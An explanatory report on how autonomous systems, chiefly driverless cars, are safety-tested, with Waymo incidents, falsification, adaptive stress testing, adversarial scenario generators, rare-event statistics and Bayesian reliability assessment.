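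Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, called the event an "operational management failure" (Fortune, 2025). That fits Waymo's account better than the explanation in CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, which attributes the stoppages to the loss of the 5G mobile network. Some cars may have lost contact, but Waymo's filing doesn't mention it, and a surge of requests could hardly have reached the staff if most connections had been down.

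Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that it can also mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there don't need to ask about each signal. This makes statistical sense, because dark signals are normally rare enough that a car detecting one has good reason to suspect a mistake, but in a blackout most signals really are dark. However, the cars then get no second opinion at some of the most chaotic junctions.

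The change also covers only power cuts. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in traffic after a fireworks show in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reports that several stalled in flooded streets in November. Neither report says whether remote assistance was overloaded, but both describe cars getting stuck at the same time. Operators should therefore staff remote assistance for the worst emergency likely to affect many cars in a city at once, rather than for average demand.

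### A wrong answer in Austin

Remote assistance can give a wrong answer even when it responds quickly. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an example from Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An unoccupied Waymo coming the other way stopped for it and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. A month earlier, Waymo had filed a recall over its cars passing school buses.

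The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. A poor image or a hasty look by the agent seems more likely than a slow connection, which Senator Markey's office raises as a possibility. Waymo told the office that the delay for agents in the United States averages 150 milliseconds, which is too short to explain a wrong answer about a stationary bus with its arms extended.

Waymo and the other companies told Markey's office that their cars can reject bad advice. A car that asks because it is uncertain has little basis for doing so, though, unless it weighs the answer against its own evidence. Suppose the car's software gives a 70% probability that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", Bayes' rule gives:

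0.7 × 0.02 / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) = 4.5%

If passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait whenever the probability that the bus is loading is above 0.1%. After one "No" it is still above that, so the car should stay where it is. A second "No" from another agent would lower the probability to just under 0.1% if the two agents' mistakes were independent, but they might not be if both agents were looking at the same poor video. Asking twice also doubles the work, which is a problem when staff are already overloaded in a power cut. A company could reserve second opinions for questions where a wrong answer might kill someone.

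### When stopping is unsafe

Cars usually stop when they are in trouble or waiting for advice. The industry calls the stable stop that ends a Level 4 fallback a "minimal risk condition", but stopping in a live traffic lane can cause a rear-end crash or hold up an ambulance. Smith has argued for years that the SAE definition needs a minimum standard. He says Level 3 is arguably the better label for a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not.

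Leaving the lane isn't always right either. The Cruise taxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it. Waymo's car did better after it hit a child on foot in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB, it stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The child had minor injuries. After a collision, it is sensible for a car to stop and then move only after a person has checked, but this requires an agent who is free to check.

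Stopping is hardly an option for some machines, such as delivery drones and insulin pumps. Even for a car, the value of stopping depends on the monitor that triggers it. In the earlier example, about 2% of alarms concern novel inputs, and the model gets a fifth of those inputs wrong. Leaving aside errors on familiar inputs, roughly one alarm in 270 prevents a mistake. Stopping at every alarm is therefore worthwhile only if that mistake would be at least 270 times as harmful as a needless stop. A car can avoid much of the harm from needless stops by responding gradually. For instance, it can slow first, then look for a place to pull over, and stop in the lane only if the danger ahead is immediate.

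Some companies can also move a stuck car remotely. Tesla's staff can drive its robotaxis at up to 10 mph, according to Markey's office. After the power cut, Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reported that Waymo's US staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but had never done so outside training.

Remote control of any kind needs a working connection. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull over if they can't reach an assistant in time. This assumes the car can find a safe place to stop without help, but an earthquake could cut the connection and block the roadside at the same time.

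## How can testers find failures nobody has listed?

Waymo's cars could cross a junction with dark signals, but its remote assistance could not cope when thousands of signals went dark at once. Engineers can't write a test for a situation nobody has thought of, but they can have a computer generate thousands of situations, simulate the system in each one, and use the results to choose what to try next. The failures it finds depend heavily on what the engineers tell it to look for.

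### From a sentence to a test

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) defines three levels of detail for describing a situation. For freeway roadworks, they might look like this:

- **Functional scenario:** a description in words, such as "a car approaches a lane that workers have closed with cones".
- **Logical scenario:** a set of parameters with ranges, such as a speed of 45 to 65 mph, 5 to 25 metres between cones, and 10 to 60 metres to a lorry in the next lane.
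- **Concrete scenario:** one value for each parameter, such as 58 mph, 12 metres and 35 metres.

Testers can run only concrete scenarios, and one logical scenario contains an unlimited number of them. Even so, a logical scenario can leave possibilities out. The ranges above don't include a cone that has fallen over, so no concrete scenario drawn from them will contain one.

Testers also have to state what the system should do. Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, turned rules from the UK Highway Code into automatic checks. For overtaking, the check measures the distance to the nearest oncoming vehicle when the car first enters the oncoming lane. In a simplified version, a car that will spend *T* seconds in that lane needs at least:

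distance = (own speed + oncoming speed) × *T*

If both vehicles travel at 13 metres per second (about 30 mph) and the manoeuvre takes 6 seconds, the car needs 156 metres.

Some of Harper and colleagues' checks apply throughout a drive or at a single moment, while others apply to the time before or after an event. A check on the time after a stop would catch a car that pulls out too soon, as the Waymo did at the police-controlled junction.

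### Why nobody can test every combination

In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) tested a simulated drone that surveys a mine. They varied five factors: whether the route turns a corner, whether it has an obstacle, whether it passes near a wall, whether the mine is lit, and whether a person is present. Coverage is the share of the 32 possible combinations that have been tested. The program picks combinations at random, so it often repeats earlier ones. If all 32 are equally likely, it needs about 130 picks on average to reach every one. In total darkness, the drone flew part of its route and then hit a bar.

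With *k* factors of *m* values each, there are *m*ᵏ combinations. Twenty factors with five values each give about 95 trillion, and testing them all at one simulation per second would take three million years. Testers can instead cover every pair of values, which takes six tests in the mine example. A pairwise plan that listed "aircraft above" and "cart below" would have included the combination that brought down Amazon's drone at Pendleton. It could still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

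Tests can cover every item on a list that is itself incomplete, as *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) points out. Proma and colleagues' 32 situations leave out dust and methane, which appear in their fuller description of a mine. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage against 95 types of conflict from a large US study of human drivers. That list comes from real driving, but it describes how people get into trouble, so it is a poor fit for a car waiting at a junction for a remote assistant.

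Testers can also let software define the categories. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025), Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues had a neural network sort 9,841 three-second recordings of German motorway traffic. They then calculated how many recordings testers would need to be 95% confident of having every known category plus an unknown one of a given frequency.

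| Categories | Recordings needed if the unknown one occurs once in 1,000 | Once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 |

The increase from 3,853 to 29,986 probably comes from the known categories. With 128 of them, some may contain only one of the 9,841 recordings, and it takes about 29,500 recordings to have a 95% chance of including something that rare. Finer categories therefore require more recordings for completeness, while coarser ones group dissimilar situations together. Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose between them. The frequencies in their data also differ from those in real traffic, because they balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane were about equally common.

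### Falsification

A search can cover a large space with fewer tests if each result guides the next. In falsification, testers write a safety rule as a formula that gives a margin as well as a pass or fail. If a car must always stay more than 2 metres from other objects, and *d*(*t*) is its distance to the nearest one at time *t*, the margin is:

ρ = minimum over *t* of [*d*(*t*) − 2]

A margin of 3 means that the car never came closer than 5 metres, and a negative margin means that it broke the rule. The search looks for the starting state *x*₀ and the inputs over time *u* that make the margin as small as possible:

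minimise ρ(*M*(*x*₀, *u*))

Here *M* is the simulator. The search stops when the margin falls below zero.

Simulated annealing, a common search method, makes small random changes to the inputs and keeps those that reduce the margin. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps a change that increases the margin. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) used this method on four simulated machines, including a quadcopter and an F-16 fighter. The researchers deliberately chose rules for which the search succeeded in 55% to 90% of runs. The other 10% to 45% missed a failure that other runs had found.

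Such a search can end in a local minimum, where every small change increases the margin even though a failure exists elsewhere. Repeating the search makes a miss less likely. If each run has a 55% chance of finding the failure, five independent runs will all miss it only about 2% of the time. But nobody knows that chance for a new system, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety.

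Combining rules can hide an approaching failure from the search. The margin for "keep 2 metres away and stay below 30 metres per second" is the smaller of the two separate margins. At a steady 29 metres per second, the speed margin is 1, so the combined margin stays at 1 while the distance margin drops from 20 to 3, and the search can't detect that a collision is getting closer. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) attributes the difficulty of the search partly to such nested minimums and maximums.

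Falsification also doesn't weight failures by how likely they are, so a crash that requires ten drivers to brake at the same instant counts as much as one that requires a child to step off the kerb.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely ways a system can fail. It treats the system's surroundings, such as other traffic or sensor noise, as an agent and uses reinforcement learning to train that agent to cause such failures.

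Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on driverless lorry software from the company Torc Robotics. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in ahead of the lorry, and the agent could only add errors to the lorry's estimate of that vehicle's position. At each time step, the agent received a reward of log *p*(*a*), where *p*(*a*) is the probability density of the error *a*. At the end of the run it received:

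- 0 if there was a collision
- −α − *c* × *d*ₘᵢₙ if there was not

The constants α and *c* are penalties, and *d*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest distance reached between the vehicles. The agent therefore receives a smaller penalty for a near miss than for a wide one, which guides it toward a crash before it has caused any.

Warner and colleagues compared the agent with random errors and with a diffusion method, which repeatedly retrains a generative model on the errors that brought the vehicles closest together.

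| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion method | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The 94.6% is less alarming than it seems. In the main experiments α was 5,000, so the agent scored higher by causing a crash even if the necessary errors were e⁵⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than harmless ones. The "most likely" failure can therefore still be extremely unlikely, and the choice of α largely determines how unlikely the errors can be before the agent stops preferring a crash.

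The agent also tended to find failures that nearly all followed a similar pattern, a common flaw called mode collapse. The diffusion method's failures were more varied and about as likely as ordinary noise, but each cost about 52 cents in computing, compared with 2 cents for the agent's.

Both methods used an error model based on a specification rather than measurements of the lorry's sensors, so they found crashes that a sensor that only just meets the specification might cause. The search favours failures, so the frequency of crashes in the tests is not a real crash rate. To estimate the real rate, testers have to weight each crash by its real probability, a technique called importance sampling.

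### Which crashes could the system have avoided?

The diffusion method caused nine collisions. Warner and colleagues classed four as unavoidable, because the lorry would have had to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, and five as failures of the planner. The deceleration needed to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead is roughly:

(closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the required braking is 2.5 metres per second squared with a gap of 20 metres, but 10 with a gap of 5 metres. A lorry that brakes too late can therefore make an avoidable crash count as unavoidable. In these tests, the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, so some of the four crashes may have been planner failures too.

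A fairer method is to put another driver in the same situation. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this with CARS, a generator that controls one vehicle near the car under test. Its reward increases when that vehicle closes in on the car or hits it, and decreases with time. After a crash, the researchers replay the scene with the other vehicle on the same path, but a model of a "careful and competent" driver controls the car's speed. That standard comes from UN rules on automated lane keeping. The researchers attribute the crash to the system only if the model driver would have avoided it.

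They applied the same test to crashes from three other generators. The last column gives the average share of time steps in which the attacking vehicle moved implausibly, for instance by accelerating or braking harder than 7 metres per second squared.

| Generator | Crashes the reference driver would avoid | Implausible movement |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
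| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

Testers can therefore learn little about the car under test from most of the crashes that the three older designs produce. Training a car to avoid those crashes might only make it too cautious.

The result depends on the reference driver. Two other driver models would have avoided 79.7% and 97.1% of the CARS crashes, and all three would have avoided 73.8%. At roundabouts, the share of crashes the main model would have avoided fell to 57.5%. That model can brake but not steer away from the recorded path, so a crash that a person could have steered around counts as unavoidable. The study also left out pedestrians and cyclists.

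Other generators try to prevent unfair tests from the start. *SaFeR* (2026) restricts the attacking vehicle to moves that should leave the car being tested a way to avoid a crash. *Dynasto* (2026) searches over starting conditions as well as the attacker's behaviour to find more varied failures that are still plausible.

### Scenarios from language models

Language models can propose situations in words, before anyone has chosen parameters. In Hodge and colleagues' edge-case generator, one model writes obstacle layouts for a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles in order. Another model criticises the layouts, the first revises them, and the robot tries them. The program then uses a rule, rather than a single objective function, to choose what to request next. It asks for similar layouts if the robot has a success score of 45 or lower, crashes more than 24 times, or reaches on average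 fewer than 75% of the tiles. Otherwise it asks for something different from recent layouts.

Hodge and colleagues used different models to write and to criticize because a single model tended to approve its own work. Small models can also get stuck on a few themes, as in mode collapse.

*TrafficAlign* (2026) used a language model to write traffic scenarios for three driving models. The models' collision rate was up to 10.8% higher in these scenarios than in those from the best earlier generator, and retraining them on the new scenarios cut their average collision rate by up to 36.1%. However, the comparison with a careful driver showed that more collisions don't necessarily make a better test.

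Language models learn from what people have written, so they are well suited to suggesting situations unknown to one engineering team but familiar to others, such as California's traffic breaks. They are less likely to suggest something nobody has described.

### Patients, scans and orders

Testers look for hidden failures in a medical model by scoring it separately on each group of patients. In *Hidden Stratification* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues did this for a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. Chest drains are a treatment for collapsed lungs, so the model did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

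Medical testers also face too many combinations. Two sexes, four age bands, five hospitals and three makes of scanner give 120 groups. If 2% of 6,000 test patients have the disease, each group has one sick patient on average. Even if a group has five sick patients and the system flags them all, its true sensitivity in that group could still be only 55%. Testers who check all 120 groups for a difference at the usual 5% significance level will find about six that appear to differ by chance, so they should confirm any weak group on new patients.

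Corruption tests make images progressively blurrier, noisier or lower in contrast. ImageNet-C, a widely used set of everyday photographs that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, has 75 versions of each picture, covering 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. For medical uses, testers must also decide at what point the software should refuse an image, because enough blur removes the small signs of eye disease. The screening software in Moga accepted 46 of 50 eyes whose images were unreadable, so it would probably have failed such a test.

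For an ordering agent, the search can vary the size and length of a jump in demand, delivery delays and supplier closures. If it simply maximises cost, it will close every supplier, which no agent could handle. As with the careful driver, a reference makes the test fairer:

score = agent's cost − cost of a simple ordering rule under the same shock

Combined shocks matter particularly because two together can cause a larger shortfall than the sum of each alone. The shop in the earlier example had a stock target of 460 cartons of milk, to cover four days at 100 a day. If either demand or the delivery time doubles, it needs 800, a shortfall of 340. If both double before the software adjusts, it needs 1,600, and the shortfall is 1,140 rather than 680. Language-model agents also vary from run to run, so testers have to repeat each combination. Running 36 combinations 30 times each takes 1,080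 simulations.

### Estimating what remains unseen

However long testers search, they need some idea of what they have missed. Suppose that in 10,000 drives, 40 kinds of event have each appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing rule, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes according to *STADS* (2018), estimates the chance that the next drive brings an unseen kind:

number of kinds seen once / number of drives = 40 / 10,000 = 0.4%

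This works because one of the 10,000 drives, picked at random, can stand in for the next drive. If each drive has one main event, the event in that drive would be new to the other 9,999 only if it is one of the 40 that occurred once, and the chance of that is 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%. For a fleet that gives half a million rides a week, that is about 12 rides an hour with a new kind of event at first, and the rate falls as the fleet encounters more kinds.

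*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case squared error of this estimate at about 0.61/*n*. With 10,000 drives, that means a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, twice the estimate. But the worst case involves many more than 40 kinds seen once. With 40, the error is usually closer to 0.1 points.

The rule assumes that drives are independent and come from the same conditions as future ones. But one snowstorm can cause the same new event in hundreds of drives, and expanding to another city changes the conditions. The estimate also depends on how testers define a "kind" of event. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, sorted 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis code and estimated that about 95% of future admissions would have a code with fewer than five examples. Broader codes would give a lower figure for the same patients.

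In simulation, the rule covers only what the simulator can produce. If the simulator doesn't model water, no number of runs will reveal a problem with floods. The rule also assumes that runs are independent, which they aren't when a search uses earlier results to choose later runs, so testers should apply it to a separate random sample. The rule estimates how often something new will happen, not whether it will be dangerous.

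### Rare events and ordinary roads

Most of these methods look for unusual failures, yet the study that Liu and colleagues cite found that over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened in unremarkable conditions. Suppose a car meets 20 cut-ins a day, and one defect causes a crash in one of every million cut-ins. Another defect causes a crash whenever there is a horse in the road, which the car encounters once in 1,000 years. The cut-in defect would cause about seven times as many crashes.

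But a developer would need about a million ordinary cut-ins to encounter the first defect once, so testers also need a directed search of ordinary situations. In Warner and colleagues' test, for example, the cut-in was routine and only the combination of sensor errors was rare.

*Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) recommends starting with well-known difficulties, such as darkness, glare and pedestrians partly hidden by vehicles. Its method gives each camera frame points for every difficulty it contains and tests the frames with the highest totals. Of the 200 frames it selected from 1,000, 98.5% contained both a listed difficulty and a pedestrian that the detector missed, compared with 34.0% of 200 random frames.

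The measure favours the method because it counts only frames with a listed difficulty, however many pedestrians the detector misses in the others. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 had no listed difficulty, so a random selection could score only about 37% on average. The detector missed a larger share of pedestrians in the random frames, about 95%, than in the frames the method selected, about 87%. Software also used the detector's own output to label frames with small or hidden pedestrians, so a frame in which the detector found nobody could appear free of difficulty.

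Random samples of ordinary driving can expose failures that every list and scoring rule misses, so they belong in the test programme alongside the searches. The right split between the two depends on the system. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) modelled tests based on selected scenarios and tests based on miles driven, and found that neither was always better.

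## How much testing shows that a failure is rare?

A search for failures can find one without showing how often it will happen. To estimate that, testers have to count failures over a known number of miles, patients or orders. Often they count none, and then they have to work out how high the failure rate could still be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has a probability *p* of failing on each mile, independently of every other mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that still fits a clean record reasonably well, set this chance to 5%:

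(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1 in 333.

The 95% means that a car with a failure rate above the bound would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% probability that this car's rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what people knew about the car before the test.

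Human drivers in Michigan have 3.00 crashes per million miles in the state data that Liu and colleagues use. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate gives *n* = 1 million, so a driverless car needs about a million crash-free miles to support the claim that it crashes no more often than people do. A hundred cars could drive that far in a year at 10,000 miles each. The million-mile figure holds only if the cars meet the same conditions as the human drivers, and equally often, according to the software engineer Thomas (2016) in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*.

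Safe cars can also fail the test. A car exactly as safe as a human driver has a 5% chance of completing a million miles without a crash. A car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and even one ten times as safe fails about a quarter of the time. If testers allow one crash, the upper bound on the crash rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the car must drive nearly 1.6 million miles to pass.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

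Deaths are far rarer than crashes. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. That would take 100 test cars about 12.5 years, running day and night at an average of 25 mph.

Stronger claims require more driving. If a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, it takes about 5 billion miles to show that it is safer at all, because chance variation easily hides a difference of that size. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, since the relative margin of error on a count of *k* is roughly 1.96/√*k*. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety.

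In a mailing-list discussion in December 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "silly". He pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place (Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Aviation regulators can see afterwards that most airliner types had few accidents, but it is harder to decide, before a new type carries passengers, whether it will be one of the rare types that have many.

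Strigini's point is stronger for anyone deciding whether to release a system. Waymo's fleet has now driven roughly 275 million miles, but it drove most of them after it had begun carrying the public.

The rule of three also depends on the trials being independent. If 100 cars with the same software pass the same row of cones on the same night, their results are closer to one independent trial than to 100. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines this problem for a nuclear reactor's protection system that an assessor is 70% confident contains no faults. If the tests might be correlated, the assessor's confidence rises with each success but levels off short of certainty, because a faulty system could also produce a long run of successes if every test repeated the same easy case.

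### What the assessor believed beforehand

Before a car goes onto public roads, engineers review its design, run simulations and check its emergency systems. Bayesian inference combines what they learn with the results of road testing. Before the road test, the assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities are called the prior, and the assessor updates them with the test results.

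But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior. An assessor might defend "I am 90% confident that the car meets its target", but not a separate probability for every failure rate above and below that target. When a test produces no failures, the probabilities that the assessor made up to complete the prior can determine the conclusion.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by using only the part of the prior that the assessor can defend. It considers every complete prior that fits that statement and reports the least favourable result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to road deaths. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the car's death rate is at or below a target ε, and let *p* be the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After *n* miles without a death, the worst case has only two possibilities: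 the car only just meets its target, or its rate is only just above *p*. A car that was much worse than *p* would be easier to catch. The odds that the car is acceptable are then:

θ / (1 − θ) × e^((*p* − ε)*n*)

For 95% confidence, these odds must reach 19 to 1. Zhao and colleagues set *p* at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε a hundred times lower. With 90% prior confidence, the odds start at 9 to 1 and must grow by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. With 10%, they start at 1 to 9 and must grow by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. With 50%, it takes 273 million miles, almost the same as under the rule of three.

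An assessor who starts at 95% confidence needs no miles at all. Strigini, a co-author, acknowledges that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. A prior of 90% that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs strong support, given that Waymo's reported rate of injury crashes is between five and six times lower than the human benchmark. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior partly on how often similar systems, checked in similar ways, turned out to be free of safety faults, but there are few such systems to count.

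A death during testing removes the advantage of a good prior. After one death, the assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, while someone who started by treating all rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion. The assessor's prior allows for a car so safe that a death would be almost impossible. In the worst case, the full 90% confidence was in such a car, and one death is strong evidence against it.

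The prior that gives the worst case for one question, such as whether the death rate is below a limit, does not give the worst case for another, such as the expected number of deaths. Zhao and colleagues show that swapping these priors makes the results too optimistic, even though each is cautious for its own question.

Poor records cause a similar problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a runtime monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In the paper's example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions in one type of traffic, with two false alarms and two missed hazards. A log that records only "four failures" does not distinguish a needless stop from a possible crash. Salako and Muhammad found that an assessor using such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions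 even when trying to be cautious. Sorting the failures correctly is also hard, because when a monitor brakes, nobody observes what would have happened if it hadn't.

### Miles from another city or another version

All the calculations so far apply to one version of the software in one set of conditions. A company that moves to a new city has to decide how much weight to give the miles it drove elsewhere. Many developers either count those miles in full or discard them.

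*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) shows how much Waymo's crash rate can vary. It counts the crashes that the company reported to NHTSA between June 2025 and April 2026, whoever caused them, and estimates the miles driven in each city.

| City | Reported crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
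| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 |

Austin's rate is about three and a half times Phoenix's. Some of that gap is probably an artefact, because the estimate assumes each city's share of recent miles equals its share of all miles since service began. Austin started late, so its share of recent miles was probably larger and its true rate lower. Even so, a crash-free million miles in Phoenix would clearly be weaker evidence of safety than a crash-free million miles in Los Angeles.

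Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to this problem by adding one more belief: the assessor's confidence that the new city is no more dangerous for the car than the old one. Suppose the car has already driven its 69 million miles without a death in city A. The further death-free miles it needs in city B for the same claim are:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles needed in B |
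|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

In the last row, city B needs more miles than city A did, despite the evidence from A, because the 90% prior confidence applied to the car in city A. For B, the assessor has only the weaker belief that the car is probably no worse there than in A. An assessor who could defend 90% confidence for B directly would need 69 million miles there.

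Past a certain point, extra miles in A increase the number of miles needed in B, because a record with no failures over a vast distance suggests that A may be extraordinarily safe for this car, which leaves more room for B to be worse. The same table applies to a software update if A stands for the old version and B for the new one.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical car that has driven through the winter and is about to start its first summer in the same city. Difficult situations, such as rain or poor visibility in heavy traffic, make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The car has also passed 200 summer scenarios. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises the assessor's confidence that the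 car fails in fewer than one summer scenario in 1,000 from 84% to 90%. Passing about 120 more summer scenarios would have had the same effect, so in this example one summer scenario provides roughly as much evidence as eight winter ones.

The benefit of more winter driving levels off, and no amount of it can make up for doubt about whether winter and summer are comparable. Summer may have fewer wet roads but more cyclists, and a car that copes well with rain may still handle cyclists badly.

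### Making a rare event common

In simulation, testers don't have to wait for rare events. Importance sampling lets them make dangerous events happen far more often than in real traffic and then correct for having done so. Let *x* be everything that other road users do in one simulated run. *P*(*x*) is its probability in real traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. *C*(*x*) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated chance of a crash per run is:

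(1/*n*) × Σ *W*(*xᵢ*) × *C*(*xᵢ*), where *W*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

The weight *W* = *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) makes each crash count less, in proportion to how much more likely the test made the conditions that caused it. The test produces run *x* with probability *q*(*x*), so on average the run contributes *q*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) × *C*(*x*). The two *q*(*x*) terms cancel, which leaves *P*(*x*) × *C*(*x*), the run's contribution under real conditions.

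Suppose another driver runs a red light at 1 in 10,000 junction crossings, and the car under test always hits that driver. The testers raise this probability to 1 in 10 in simulation, so they give each crash a weight of (1/10,000) / (1/10) = 1/1,000. A run of 1,000 simulated crossings produces about 100 crashes. Their weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 crossings gives about 1 in 10,000, the true rate. Ordinary simulation would need about a million crossings to produce 100 crashes, and 1,000 crossings would probably produce none.

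The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions of the whole test, but a single test can still give a misleading result. Suppose the car also crashes whenever a cyclist rides out from behind a bus, which happens at another 1 in 10,000 crossings, and the testers haven't thought to make that more frequent in the test. About nine tests in ten will include no such crash and give an estimate of half the true crash rate. The other one will include one such crash, at nearly full weight, and give an estimate five or six times the true rate. Importance sampling works well only if the testers or their software can largely predict which situations are dangerous.

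### Fourteen driving skills

Liu and colleagues used importance sampling in a two-part study from the University of Michigan in October 2026. They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 driving system widely used by researchers, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track. The operating domain was city streets in daytime, in sunny or cloudy weather, with a 30 mph speed limit. To simplify the work, they gave the software the true position of every object, so its perception could not fail.

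They began with a competency test that covers 14 skills. For each skill, they described the situation with a few parameters. For a cut-in, these are the other vehicle's distance and relative speed when it starts to change lanes. They took realistic values from recorded traffic, including 11,701 real cut-ins, and graded each combination by how hard the car would have to brake. They discarded the trivial and impossible cases and sampled the hardest remaining ones most densely. That gave 783 cases, which they ran three times each, and the car fails a skill if it collides even once.

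Autoware passed six of the 14. The table also gives the verdicts from the study's first version, in which Liu and colleagues reported a different six passes.

| Skill | Runs with a collision | October 2026 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to a cut-in | 0% | Pass | Fail |
| Following a vehicle | 0% | Pass | Pass |
| Vehicle drifting in from the next lane | 0% | Pass | Fail |
| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 0% | Pass | Pass |
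| Stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane | 0% | Pass | Pass |
| Obeying a traffic light | 0% | Pass | Pass |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 2.6% | Fail | Pass |
| Vehicle turning right in front of the car | 2.8% | Fail | Fail |
| Joining a roundabout | 6.7% | Fail | Pass |
| Turning right | 32.4% | Fail | Fail |
| Vehicle joining a roundabout | 45.9% | Fail | Fail |
| Vehicle turning left in front of the car | 55.6% | Fail | Fail |
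| Oncoming vehicle in the car's lane | 71.2% | Fail | Fail |
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 78.8% | Fail | Fail |

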